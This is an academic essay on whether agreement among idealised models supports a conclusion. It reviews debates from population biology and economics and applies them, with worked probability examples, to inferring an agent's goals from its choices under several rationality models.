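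### Assumptions that stay the same

Checking whether a result survives changes in some assumptions does not show what would happen if the others changed. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011) base their case in *Buyer beware* on these untested assumptions. In one of their examples, the ecologist Henry Horn tested whether the results of his forest succession model depended on the false assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he did not test the model's other false assumptions. Another example is the revenue equivalence theorem in economics, according to which different kinds of auction bring in the same revenue on average. The theorem survives changes to many assumptions, but it fails if the bidders' valuations are not independent of one another.

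Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery and does not confirm anything. They argue that it could confirm a causal claim only if modelers had replaced every false assumption with a true one and still got the result. They also doubt that varied assumptions are easy to find, because modelers tend to draw their alternatives from one standard toolbox. A couple of alternatives that give the same result are therefore hardly independent evidence.

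Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that no model could pass a test that required replacing every false assumption. By that standard, a model whose gravitational constant was wrong by 0.3% would not represent gravity at all. They are surely right, and the demand for perfection can be dropped. They largely agree with their critics about the toolbox, and they hope that other scientists with other training will try different assumptions and sometimes set out to break the result. They say the auction theorem depends on an assumption economists know to be false, so its robustness in other respects gives no reason to trust it. That reply works because somebody did vary the assumption about valuations, but it doesn't help with a false assumption that nobody has thought to vary.

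Houkes and Vaesen argue in *Robust!* that "robustness analysis cannot confirm its own constraints." If a modeler chooses a family of models before the analysis starts, the analysis takes the family's credibility for granted and can't add to it. If the modeler instead explores without restriction, any agreement might come from the limits of the search, unless the search covered every conceivable model.

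They illustrate this with models of how new technologies spread. Saviotti and Mani simulated competing products using equations that ecologists use for competing species. They found that, where competition is intense, technologies disappear at least as fast as new ones arrive, and this result held across a range of growth rates and strengths of interaction. But if someone observes cell phones disappearing from the market at a high rate, it would be premature to conclude that competition is the cause, because other models of the same market do not include competition. In one, consumers copy each other, and in another, old technology gradually falls into disrepair. Varying the parameters in Saviotti and Mani's model does not show which kind of model is right.

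Houkes and Vaesen are more moderate than the other sceptics. They accept that agreement can give some additional reason to believe a shared prediction if the family of models is credible to begin with and its members differ a good deal. The result must then be limited to systems the family represents. Likewise, a goal inferred from a set of rationality models must be limited to agents that choose in one of the ways the set allows.

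### From populations to goals

The sceptics were mostly discussing what Woodward calls derivational robustness. Inferring the same goal from one record of behavior under several rationality models is a case of inferential robustness, so their objections may not apply to it.

The complaint about nonempirical confirmation does not apply unchanged to goal inference. The observer has watched the agent, and if the agent has a goal, that goal helped cause its behavior. This is the causal link that Harris finds missing in Levins's case, but analyzing one record of behavior under ten rationality models still provides only one such link. The observer is like someone who steps on a single scale and looks up the reading in ten conversion tables, each correcting for temperature or altitude slightly differently. If all the tables give about 300 pounds, the choice of table doesn't matter, but the tables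 would also agree if the person were holding a suitcase, so their agreement is not evidence that the person weighs 300 pounds.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. The agent's behavior is evidence about its goals, but analyzing it with ten models instead of one adds no new behavior. Anyone with the record of behavior and the list of models could have worked out that the models agree without observing the agent again.

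Houkes and Vaesen summarize Woodward's own doubts about inferential robustness, which follow an argument by Orzack and Sober. Suppose that the data D, together with any one of the alternative assumptions A1, A2, …, An, implies the conclusion H. H follows from D if the list of assumptions is complete, because one of them must then be true, but not if the list may omit the true one. Complete lists are practically unattainable, and Woodward sees no clear way to relax this requirement and still have reason to believe H. He concludes that inferential robustness does not confirm H, and that its main use is to expose hidden assumptions shared by otherwise different models, which researchers might then test.

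The number of models on a list does not show whether the list covers most of the possibilities. An observer who includes the Boltzmann model at a hundred values of β has a hundred entries that differ only in one number, and could have had a thousand by choosing more values.

Completeness is a worse problem for inferring goals than Woodward's argument suggests. In most sciences, a complete list of models would settle the question if anyone could write it down. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that a complete list of planners would never settle what an agent's goal is. Any agreement about the goal therefore comes from an incomplete list, so by Woodward's standard it confirms nothing.

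### Models that share one reward and correct beliefs

The common rationality models differ in how well the agent plans and how it treats delay, but they usually assume that the agent has one fixed reward function and correct beliefs about what its actions lead to. Both assumptions hold for the optimal agent, the Boltzmann agent at every β above 0, the agent that sees one step ahead, and the hyperbolic discounter at every k.

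Now the items X and Y are in sealed packages, each one step away, and the agent chooses between them ten times, taking X every time. As before, the preferred item is worth 2 to the agent and the other is worth 1, and one step of delay multiplies either value by 0.9. Under every model in the set, the choices favor GX, the goal under which X is worth more. For the optimal agent, the one-step agent and the hyperbolic discounter, they rule out GY. For the Boltzmann agent with β = 2, each choice of X is exp(2 × 0.9) ≈ 6 times as probable under GX as under GY, so ten choices favor GX by exp(18), or about 66 million to 1.

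But the agent may have the packages mixed up. It may want Y, believe that Y is in the package that holds X, and never get to open one. It would then make the same choices as an agent that wants X and has correct beliefs. Suppose an observer gives such a mix-up a probability of 10%, whichever goal the agent has, and expects it to last through all ten choices. For an optimal agent, the record has a probability of 0.9 under GX and 0.1 under GY, so it favors GX by only 9 to 1. More choices don't help, and neither does averaging over more values of β or k. Nearly all of the apparent certainty came from the assumption, shared by every model in the set, that the agent knows which package holds which item.

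The assumption of a fixed reward can fail just as quietly. Suppose the agent knows what is in the packages, wants X in the morning and wants Y in the evening. The observer's record has no times in it and shows six choices of X and four of Y. An agent that always takes the better option would not alternate like this with one fixed reward, so only the Boltzmann models are left. They favor GX by a factor of

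exp(0.9β × (6 − 4)) = exp(1.8β)

which is above 1 for every positive β and about 37 at β = 2. The agreement over β is complete, yet the goal it points to is one the agent has only in the morning. A single line of algebra also guarantees this agreement in advance, so trying a hundred values of β would be the same calculation a hundred times over.

Orzack and Sober's three cases apply fairly directly here. If the observer knows that one model in the set is true, then the agent has a fixed reward and correct beliefs, and the ten choices of X support GX. This support is only as strong as the true model makes it, and it is not proof, since the Boltzmann model makes GX only probable. Someone who programmed the agent might know that one of the models is true, but they would know it from having written the program, and agreement between the models could not replace that knowledge.

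More often the observer knows that every model in the set is false, since nobody expects a real agent to follow any of these equations exactly. Whether GX is right then depends on how the models are false. GX is probably still right if the agent is only a little more erratic than the Boltzmann model allows, but it is exactly wrong if the agent has mixed up the packages. The models agree equally well in both cases, so the observer can't use their agreement to tell which case it is.

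An observer who doesn't know whether any of the models is true has reason to believe GX only to the extent that there is reason to believe the two assumptions the models share. Houkes and Vaesen make this point about families of models, and it is pressing in IRL, where the few models in common use are the kind of small set that worried Odenbaugh and Alexandrova.

Sceptics can still accept that the observer learns something from the agreement. In the example with ten choices, it shows that the verdict for GX does not depend on β, on k or on how far ahead the agent looks, so the observer can turn to the agent's beliefs and whether its wants are stable. The observer can test the beliefs by opening the packages in front of the agent, and the stability of its wants by recording when it makes each choice. If the agent switches to Y once it sees what the packages contain, its earlier choices came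 from a mistaken belief, which trying more values of β or k would not have revealed.

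## The case for support: a shared core explains the agreement

The sceptics judge each model as a whole, and by that standard an idealized model is false. Levins objected that most scientific models are partly true and partly false. If several models share a true part and differ in their false parts, the true part may explain why they agree.

### Two results from population biology

Levins's main example, from 1966, is the claim that uncertain environments favor broad niches. Species in such environments tend to evolve to cope with many conditions, often through polymorphism (several distinct types in one population), rather than specialize in one.

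A small calculation shows why uncertainty matters. Suppose conditions are wet 60% of the time and dry 40%. Wet specialists multiply by 2 in wet conditions and by 0.2 in dry ones, and dry specialists do the reverse. If wet and dry patches lie side by side and every animal uses both, wet specialists multiply by the average, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.28 per generation. They do better than an equal mix of the two types, which multiplies by only 1.1. But if whole generations are wet or dry, the growth factors multiply over time, and wet specialists average 2^0.6 × 0.2^0.4 ≈ 0.80 per generation. They die out, while the mix still multiplies by 1.1 every generation, provided the two types stay equal in number.

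Levins's first model is similar. It has two environments and gives every type a fitness curve of the same shape, with its peak at a different environment. Real curves differ in height and steepness. His second model has a continuous range of environments and a fixed total of fitness to spread across them, so adapting to one environment doesn't help in another. Under uncertainty, the best population spreads its fitness in proportion to how often each environment occurs, so a more variable environment calls for a broader niche. Both models identify the best population but ignore inheritance, which might stop a species from reaching it. The third model therefore includes a gene with two variants and allows only the mixtures that inheritance can produce. Uncertainty still favors a broad niche if the environment varies enough.

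Levins contrasted this with the claim that a high growth rate leads to a smaller average population. That claim follows from the logistic equation,

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

where x is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when uncrowded, and K is the number that the environment can support. The biologist Egbert Leigh derived the same claim from a system of many predators and prey that has no K in it. But Levins traced both results to one feature of the models, which is that a high r also makes an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended r to mean that, and it may not be true of real species. The claim can even reverse if the equation includes a term −hx for animals lost to an outside predator. In a constant environment the population then settles at K(1 − h/r), which rises with r. With h = 0.1, it is 0.8K when r is 0.5 and 0.9K when r is 1.

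Two quite different models agreed on the claim about growth rates, but Levins still said that nobody could assert it as a biological fact. The models agreed because they shared a feature that was an accident of the mathematics. He trusted the claim about niches because it still held when his third model removed a simplification that the first two shared, not because of the number of models.

### The core and the parts that vary

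Levins set out the reasoning more formally in his 1993 reply to Orzack and Sober. Let C be the common core, and let V1, V2 and so on be the parts that differ from model to model. Modelers add these parts for convenience, or because each may hold in some cases. Suppose that C together with V1 implies a result R, that C together with V2 also implies R, and so on through the set. Then

C and (V1 or V2 or V3 or …) implies R.

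If the Vs cover all the admissible alternatives, one of them must hold, so the part in brackets adds nothing and C alone implies R. In the niche example, C could plausibly be the assumption, shared by all three models, that growth factors multiply from one generation to the next.

This reasoning supports R as a claim about the world only if two conditions hold. The varying parts must span the range of plausible assumptions, because otherwise R may depend on something that none of them changed. Modelers also need a separate reason to believe C, because the argument shows only what follows from C. For Levins, that reason comes from observation, used both to choose C and to test what follows from it. A modeler who is confident of C can use R as a prediction, while one who doubts C can test it by looking for R in nature.

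Taken strictly, the proof doesn't answer the sceptics' objection. If the Vs exhaust the alternatives, one of them is true, and if C is also true, one of the models is true as a whole. Orzack and Sober already accept R in that case. If every V is false, as is usually the case in idealized models, the Vs don't exhaust the alternatives and the proof fails.

Levins's reply therefore depends on a looser version he gives for incomplete sets. The more inclusive the set of Vs, the more confident a modeler can be that C implies R, or at least that it usually does. He grants that "C usually implies R" isn't exciting as mathematics but thinks it may be good biology. This is an inductive step from the assumptions modelers have tried to the ones they haven't. The step is reasonable, but it can go wrong, as it would have for anyone who trusted the growth-rate claim after two models.

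The step is easier to justify when the Vs are vague. Levins preferred models that assume only that one quantity rises or falls with another, without specifying an equation. An exact fitness curve is almost certainly false, but the assumption that fitness falls as conditions move away from the best covers every falling curve and could well be true.

### Weisberg's robust theorems

Weisberg turned this reasoning into a four-step procedure. The modeler first looks for a result that a varied group of models share, and then for the structure in those models that produces it. Together these give a robust theorem of the form "other things equal, if this structure is present, this result will occur." Third, the modeler interprets the mathematics as a description of real things. Finally, the modeler varies the situation to find out what breaks the link between structure and result, and may then be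 able to replace "other things equal" with a definite list of exceptions.

His example is the Volterra principle, which comes from the simplest model of predators and prey. With N prey and P predators,

dN/dt = rN − aNP

dP/dt = baNP − mP

where r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a is the rate at which predators catch prey, and b is the rate at which they turn caught prey into offspring. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, which are r/a predators and m/(ab) prey.

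A pesticide that kills both species lowers r and raises m, so it reduces the average number of predators and increases the average number of prey. Suppose a = 0.01, b = 0.5, r = 1 and m = 0.5, which gives an average of 100 of each. If a pesticide lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, the averages become 80 predators and 140 prey, so a farmer who sprays to get rid of the prey increases their average number by 40%.

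Other features of this model are fragile. Its populations rise and fall forever, in swings whose size depends on the starting numbers, and both features disappear if the environment can support only a limited number of prey. But the pesticide still has the same kind of effect. With a limit of 500 prey and the other numbers unchanged, it raises the prey from 100 to 140 and lowers the predators from 80 to about 58. Weisberg adds that the principle also holds when each predator has a maximum rate of catching prey.

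Following the ecologist Joan Roughgarden, Weisberg identifies the shared structure as one in which the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators and the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. The robust theorem is that, other things equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators in any system with this structure. It isn't specific to any species, so it could apply to lynx and hares or to HIV and the cells it infects. The result is almost obvious once the structure is explicit, but finding the structure was hard, and comparing models helped.

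Weisberg agrees with the sceptics that a mathematical exercise can't by itself confirm a claim about nature. In his view, robustness analysis identifies the robust theorem, but the support for it comes from low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a mathematical framework can adequately represent a kind of phenomenon. Suppose a biologist has watched a population grow logistically for 20 generations. Predicting that this will continue is somewhat risky. Predicting that the logistic model will keep giving the right population size if the growth stays logistic is much safer, because biologists have long used that equation to describe such growth. Similarly, because equations like Volterra's have succeeded in the past, ecologists are justified in reading "this structure mathematically implies this result" as "this structure would cause this result."

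A robust theorem is only a conditional, so to predict what a pesticide will do to a particular pest, an ecologist must also show that the pest and its predators have the required structure and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg prefers direct evidence for this but thinks that modeling can partly replace it. He says that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all contain the structure, the real phenomenon very likely does too.

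That is the weakest step in Weisberg's account. Modelers choose the structure their models share, and they may all have chosen it because it was convenient. Houkes and Vaesen warn that robustness analysis may have little or no value for evaluating models, and their warning applies most strongly to this step. The rest of Weisberg's account doesn't depend on it.

### What a modeler gains from another derivation

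The sceptics have since raised a different objection. As Lehtinen summarizes it, *The epistemic status of derivational robustness* (McLoone, Orzack and Sober, 2025) argues that existing defenses of robustness require people to update their beliefs on tautologies. In Levins's scheme, if C and V2 imply R, then "C and V2 imply R" is a truth of logic. Standard probability theory assigns every truth of logic a probability of 1 from the start, and learning something already certain can't change the probability of anything else. On this view, nobody has shown what a modeler gains by deriving R again.

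Lehtinen replies that the standard theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of their beliefs, which no ecologist does. Volterra's model assumes that prey can't take cover. Before anyone had modeled prey that can, an ecologist might reasonably have suspected that the pesticide result depended on this assumption. Deriving the result without it removes the suspicion, so the ecologist should become more confident that the result depends on the core. By the same reasoning, a derivation of R that leaves out C should make the ecologist less confident that R depends on C.

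Two restrictions limit the support that agreement provides. First, if a modeler added "the moon is made of green cheese" to Volterra's equations and derived the same result, the added claim would gain no support, because the derivation doesn't need it. Second, how much a modeler learns from another derivation depends on how strongly they suspected that the result relied on the assumption it replaces. They learn almost nothing if everyone already considered that assumption irrelevant.

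Lehtinen calls the modeler's gain non-empirical because it concerns the link from C to R, not whether R is true. Evidence for one result can still indirectly support another. Many climate models share a core that includes rising carbon dioxide, and they reproduce the warming so far and predict more. Runs without the extra carbon dioxide typically fail to reproduce the observed rise of about 1 °C. If the same core produces both results, temperature records that match the first also lend some support to the second. Lehtinen admits that this support is indirect and may never be very strong. In *The Unity of Robustness*, Dethier makes the stronger claim that agreement among models can confirm a result in the same way as agreement among experiments, a comparison that Harris rejects.

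McLoone and colleagues are right about a logically perfect reasoner, but Lehtinen's reply seems right about everyone else, since people often learn from proofs. This kind of proof shows them that a conclusion needs fewer assumptions than they had feared, which helps only if they have some reason to believe the remaining assumptions.

### The scheme applied to goals

For goal inference, C might be "the agent usually picks what serves its goal better." Each V is then a particular pattern of error, such as Boltzmann noise or fatigue, and R is the goal attributed to the agent given its observed behavior. Most rationality models only assign probabilities to behavior, so C and V rarely imply that the agent has a certain goal. R is therefore better stated as "this behavior favors GX over GY."

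Suppose items X and Y are each one step away, and the agent chooses between them ten times. It takes Y on its third and seventh choices and X on the other eight. As before, X is worth 2 and Y is worth 1 under GX, these values are swapped under GY, and one step of delay multiplies either value by 0.9. Let C mean that, in every choice, the agent is more likely than not to take the item it values more.

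| How the agent chooses | Does C hold? | Goal favored by the ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the item it values more 90% of the time | Yes | GX, by about 530,000 to 1 |
| Boltzmann, β = 2 | Yes | GX, by about 49,000 to 1 |
| Gets tired: 95% reliable for five choices, then 60% | Yes | GX, by about 23,000 to 1 |
| Rarely pays attention: 99% reliable on the third and seventh choices, 51% on the rest | Yes | GY, by about 7,100 to 1 |
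| Indifferent: takes X 80% of the time under either goal | No | Neither |
| Value-reversing: takes the item it values more 10% of the time | No | GY, by about 530,000 to 1 |

The inattentive agent shows that C does not imply R. An observer who tried only the first three patterns might conclude that it does, because all three favor GX. But someone may grab the nearest sandwich on eight days out of ten and choose soup on the two days when they stop to think. Those two choices are much better evidence of what they like than the other eight, even though they are at least slightly more likely to pick what they prefer on every day. The observer's three patterns fail Levins's first condition because they do not span the plausible range of patterns of error.

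The observer could repair the argument by strengthening the core. Let C now mean that the agent takes what it values more with the same probability q in every choice, and that q is above one half. Each choice of X then favors GX by q/(1 − q), and each choice of Y counts against GX by the same factor. With eight of one and two of the other, the record favors GX by

[q/(1 − q)]^6

which is greater than 1 for every q above one half. C now implies R whatever the value of q, but the stronger core is harder to believe, since real agents do pay more attention at some times than at others. Moving an assumption from the varying parts into the core makes the implication easier to prove and the core less likely to be true.

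The proof is so short that there is no point in trying many values of q. Levins recommended multiple models for cases where nobody can offer a general proof that C implies R, and such cases are common in goal inference. An agent may plan over many steps, discount the future in an unknown way and misjudge its chances, and the observer may have no idea whether the attribution depends on how these errors combine. Trying models with different combinations is then informative. By Lehtinen's standard, the most informative models change an assumption the observer doubted, so adding a limit on attention would be more useful here than trying another value of β.

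In Weisberg's form, the robust theorem is that, other things equal, this record favors GX if the agent is equally reliable in every choice and right more often than not. "Other things equal" excludes cases where the agent has mixed up the packages or wants different things at different times of day. Weisberg's fourth step is to look deliberately for such exceptions and list whatever breaks the inference.

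### Whether the core holds

The last two agents in the table have no such core. The indifferent agent's goal has no effect on what it does, and the value-reversing agent usually takes what it values less. Inferring GX under a thousand patterns of error is not evidence against either agent if every pattern assumes C. The observer has learned what the agent wants on the assumption that it usually picks what serves its goal better, and still has to find out whether that assumption is true.

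Ecologists can test whether a predator's death rate controls the number of its prey by removing some predators and counting the prey. They can also spray a field and see whether the pest increases, and if it doesn't, something in the theorem or its application is wrong. Inferred goals can be tested only partly in this way. An observer can predict what an agent that wants X will do in a new situation, and a failed prediction may refute a particular pattern of error. But the sign-reversed pair, in which the agent wants the opposite and pursues it perversely, makes the same prediction in every situation, so no test of behavior can favor C over its reversal.

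Low-level confirmation is also harder to get. Ecologists trust their equations partly because the equations could have failed to fit. But every policy is optimal under some reward function, so some reward function will always fit an agent's behavior, and the fit is no evidence that the agent has those goals. C is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, and their example, that people do not reliably choose what they value less, is close to C.

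So the separate reason to believe C must come from something other than the behavior the observer is interpreting. One source is the agent's behavior in tasks where the observer already knows the agent's goal, provided the agent chooses the same way in those tasks.

Knowing how the agent works can also give an observer reason to believe C. Suppose an observer knows that a chess program searches for the move with the highest score but knows neither the scoring rule nor how far ahead the program looks. Over many games, the program repeatedly gives up a bishop to keep a knight. The observer tries different search depths and different ways the program might cut its search short, and under all of them these exchanges favor a rule that scores knights above bishops. The observer already has good reason to believe C from knowing how the program works, so the agreement removes a real doubt about whether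 the exchanges were only a side effect of a shallow search.

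## The Bayesian case: how much agreement is worth

An observer seldom knows as much about an agent as a programmer knows about a chess program. Usually the core assumption is only probable, and so is each pattern of error that might go with it. Bayesians assign a probability to each of these and calculate how confident the observer should be about the goal. On this view, agreement among the models can support a conclusion about the goal without proving it.

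### A floor under the goal's probability

The calculation rests on the law of total probability, by which the probability of a claim is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how probable each case is. (The derivation is original here and does not come from the literature on robustness.) Let D be the record of behavior, G the goal, and m1, m2 and so on the rationality models in the observer's set. Let e be the probability, given D, that the agent follows none of them. Then

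P(G | D) = Σ P(G | D, mi) P(mi | D) + P(G | D, none of them) × e

where the sum runs over the models in the set. Suppose every one of these models gives G a probability of at least t. Their weights P(mi | D) add up to 1 − e, so the sum is at least t(1 − e). The last term can't be negative, so

P(G | D) ≥ t(1 − e).

With t = 0.9 and e = 0.3, G has a probability of at least 0.63. It may be higher, because an agent that follows none of the models may still want G. If G has a probability of exactly 0.9 under every model, its overall probability is between 0.63 and 0.93, depending on how likely the observer thinks agents outside the set are to want G.

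The bound does not depend on the weights of the individual models. Suppose e is 0.3 and the observer has two models and can't choose between them. If one gives G a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the floor is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If both give it at least 0.9, the floor is at least 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the observer doesn't need to know which model is right. Agreement doesn't reduce e, however, because e depends on how well the set covers the ways the agent might choose, and models can agree completely while covering very few of them.

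If all rationality models are false, e equals 1 and the floor is zero. The observer can avoid this by requiring only that a model be close enough to the agent. Each case then becomes "the agent chooses enough like mi that D supports G to degree t or more", with each possible agent assigned to only one model. The derivation is unchanged, and e becomes the probability that no model in the set is close enough. Harris uses a similar notion from the philosopher Wendy Parker, that a model is adequate for a purpose if it is reliable enough for that purpose, whatever else it gets wrong. The observer then has to judge which departures from a model are harmless, and may be wrong.

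Estimating e is also difficult because it is a probability given D, so it depends on how likely D would be if the agent followed some model that nobody has listed. The observer cannot calculate that likelihood and has to judge it instead.

### What a second choice adds

In the two-item example, the agent took X, one step away, over Y, three steps away. Suppose the observer starts with even odds on the two goals and gives a weight of 0.6 to the Boltzmann model with β = 2, 0.3 to the model that sees one step ahead, and 0.1 to the value-reversing model, which picks the worse option. Each combination of a goal and a model starts with half the model's weight. Multiplying by the probability of taking X gives

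GX: 0.3 × 0.895 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.418

GY: 0.3 × 0.247 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.274

and GX has a probability of 0.418/(0.418 + 0.274), or about 0.60.

Now the items swap places and the agent takes X again, although it is three steps away and Y is only one. An agent that sees one step ahead would have taken Y under either goal, so this choice refutes the one-step model. The Boltzmann agent takes the distant X with probability 0.753 under GX and 0.105 under GY. The value-reversing agent takes it only under GY. The new totals are

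GX: 0.268 × 0.753 ≈ 0.202

GY: 0.074 × 0.105 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.058

which puts GX at about 0.78.

| | Probability of GX | Weight of Boltzmann model | Weight of one-step model | Weight of value-reversing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any choice | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| After the first choice | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| After the second choice | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 |

The rise from 0.60 to 0.78 came from new data, not from agreement between models. The two surviving models disagree sharply, since GX has a probability of 0.96 under the Boltzmann model and zero under the value-reversing model. An observer whose set contained only the Boltzmann model would have t = 0.96 and e = 0.19, so the floor is 0.78. The floor is also the exact answer here, because GX has zero probability under the one model outside the set.

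We can test what agreement adds by using more models that agree while keeping the same two choices. If the Boltzmann model's starting weight is divided equally among β = 1, β = 2 and β = 4, these models give GX probabilities of 0.84, 0.96 and more than 0.99 after both choices. The overall probability of GX is then 0.77, slightly lower than with one Boltzmann model, because β = 1 is less decisive. The value-reversing model still has a weight of 0.19.

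More data of the same kind can lower the probability of GX. If the items keep swapping places and the agent takes X ten times in a row, that probability falls to 0.46. A Boltzmann agent with β = 2 that wants X would probably have taken Y at least once by then, whereas a value-reversing agent that wants Y takes X every time, so the ten choices are evidence for the value-reversing agent. The drop is partly due to a poor set of models. If half of the Boltzmann model's starting weight of 0.6 had gone to the optimal agent, the probability of GX would be 0.77 after the same ten choices. But even an observer who gave the optimal agent the full 0.6 could never get GX above 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86, because an optimal agent that wants X and a value-reversing agent that wants Y always choose alike.

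### Independent routes and shared errors

Older attempts to quantify the value of agreement put it much higher. The philosopher William Wimsatt considered n ways of detecting a result, each of which misleads with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them mislead is pⁿ, so three methods that each mislead 30% of the time would all mislead only 2.7% of the time. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, extended Wimsatt's account to economics. They describe refining economic models as triangulation by independent means, which economists need because it is hard to tell which of their idealizations do harm.

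But models usually share many of their simplifications, so their errors are rarely independent. Schupbach points out in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that learning that one model is misleading is often a good reason to distrust the others. If three models share an assumption that has a 20% chance of making them all misleading, the chance that all three mislead is at least 20%, and adding a fourth model with the same assumption will not lower that minimum.

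Experiments have this problem too. Two experiments that suspend different particles in water may go wrong together because of the container, the lighting or the water itself. So the failure of independence is no reason to treat models as a special case, and Dethier argues that nothing else is either. In his view, a model's output is evidence in the same way as a reading on a radar gun, and the same formula covers both. For two pieces of evidence E1 and E2 and a hypothesis H,

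P(E1 and E2 | H) / P(E1 and E2 | not H) = [S(H) / S(not H)] × L1 × L2

where L1 and L2 say how many times as probable each piece of evidence is if H is true as if it is false. S(H) measures how strongly the two go together if H is true. It is the probability of E2 given E1 and H, divided by the probability of E2 given H alone. S(not H) is the same thing if H is false.

Suppose two reports each have a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.4 if it is false. If they are independent whether or not H is true, the S terms cancel and together the reports favor H by 2 × 2 = 4 to 1. If the second report is a copy of the first, S(H) is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and S(not H) is 1/0.4 = 2.5. The pair then favors H by 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2 to 1, the same as a single report. Most groups of models fall between these two cases, though a Boltzmann model at β = 2.1 is nearly a copy of one at β = 2.

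Dethier's formula is a theorem, and it applies to models and instruments alike. The values that go into it have to come from elsewhere, and Dethier accepts that they will usually be less favorable for models. Researchers can build many different models of a phenomenon mainly when they know little about it, because detailed knowledge rules most candidates out. When they know that little, each model's output is weak evidence. With experiments, by contrast, knowing more makes more methods available. Jean Perrin could measure Avogadro's number in many ways because physicists already knew how it was related to other quantities. By the same reasoning, an observer with a dozen plausible rationality models for one agent may not know much about how that agent chooses.

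He also separates two benefits that experiments usually provide together. Repeating an experiment adds data, which reduces random error, while changing the apparatus reduces the chance that a fault in one instrument explains the result. In goal inference, the agent's second choice added data. Running another model on the old record changes the apparatus without adding data, and it helps only if the old model had a fault that the new one lacks.

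As Dethier reads Houkes and Vaesen, agreement can raise confidence in a result only up to the observer's confidence that some model in the family is accurate, which is 1 − e. He notes that this isn't strictly right, because the hypothesis may be true even if all the models fail. With e = 0.3 the ceiling would be 0.7, but the formula for P(G | D) gives a probability as high as 0.93 if every agent outside the set also wants G. The ceiling holds when agents outside the set do not want G, as in the two-item example, where the remaining possibility is a value-reversing agent that wants Y.

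### Ruling out rival explanations

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, abandons independence and treats robustness as a way to eliminate rival explanations. Detecting a result by a new means supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis strongly predicts that result, while a rival that explained the earlier detections predicts its absence. His example is the jittery motion of pollen grains in water, which Robert Brown observed in 1827. One possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. When experimenters saw inorganic particles move in the same way, they could drop that explanation, and Einstein's account, in which water molecules knock the particles about, gained support.

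Swapping the items in the two-item example served the same purpose as the inorganic particles. After the first choice, short-sightedness could explain why the agent took X. But a short-sighted agent would have switched to Y after the swap, and this agent took X again.

Schupbach believes that his account applies just as well when the means of detection are models. Harris disputes this in *Robustness Reexamined*. Molecular collisions, if they happen, explain why particles move in an experiment. But if two epidemic models both predict that an intervention will end an outbreak, the fact that it would end a real one can't by itself explain what the equations imply. The hypothesis would also have to include the claim that both models are adequate for answering this question, and not by luck. For example, a drug model in which the liver does the work of the kidneys may still predict the right concentration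 in the blood by luck.

Models usually make incompatible assumptions, and Harris argues that this leaves Schupbach with a dilemma. If a modeler thinks that at most one of two such models can be adequate, the hypothesis that both are adequate has zero probability. If the modeler thinks that the difference between them is irrelevant, both must give the same result, so no rival explanation predicts that the second model will fail to give it. Harris argues that a modeler who isn't sure whether the difference matters is unsure which of these two positions to take, and that Schupbach's conditions fail in both.

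That last step does not seem to follow. Someone who gives each position a 50% chance can give some probability to the hypothesis that both models are adequate, and some to the rival explanation that the result depends on the first model's special assumption. Deriving the result without that assumption then rules out the rival explanation, as Schupbach's account requires. Lehtinen also objects, on different grounds, that Schupbach requires the hypothesis to make the next detection nearly certain. A modeler could be that sure of the next derivation only if the changed assumption already seemed irrelevant, in which case the modeler learns very little from it. Schupbach might be able to relax this requirement, but Lehtinen is right that the interesting cases are those where the result could easily have disappeared.

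Harris still gives agreement between incompatible models some weight. She imagines a detective who knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder. Everyone else can only guess or lie. As more people name the same suspect, it becomes more likely that the witness is among them, so the detective should become more confident even though nothing explains why they all agree.

Suppose there are ten people in the room and four equally likely suspects, and that everyone but the witness names a suspect at random. After five people have all named the first suspect, the chance that one of them is the witness is 5/10, the same as before they spoke, so the suspect is guilty with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. After nine people have named the same suspect, the probability is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925. In terms of the bound, t is 1 and e falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because the detective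 has questioned more of the room. e would have fallen by the same amount whatever those people said.

The detective knows how many people are in the room. Harris acknowledges that a modeler similarly needs a justified idea of which models might be adequate and how well the chosen ones sample them. Adding a model that represents a new way the agent might choose is like questioning another person. Trying another value of β is more like questioning the same person again, unless the observer had real doubts about how noisy the agent is.

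### Indirect support

Observations that match one result can also support another that shares its core assumptions, as when temperature records support a projection of future warming. Lehtinen (2017), in *Derivational Robustness and Indirect Confirmation*, illustrates this with continental drift. The theory implies that the climate of any place has changed over the Earth's history. It also predicts that lava on the ocean floor will record different magnetic directions depending on when it cooled. Scientists found this pattern in the 1950s. The pattern doesn't follow from the claim about climate, but it supports that claim by supporting the theory behind both.

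Robustness can help in two ways. It can show that data are relevant to a result nobody had connected them with, because the models that yield the result also have other consequences that the data confirm. It can also strengthen a known connection between data and a result by showing that the result comes from the models' shared core rather than from a false detail.

Lehtinen later added that both results must be robust. Suppose two climate models reproduce past warming, but only one has produced a projection of the future. The projection might depend on false assumptions peculiar to that model, in which case the temperature records would not support it. If modelers get the same projection from the other model, such dependence is less likely and the records support the projection more strongly. This support could be lost if someone later reproduced past warming with a model that left out the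 core. The records would then no longer support the core or, through it, the projection.

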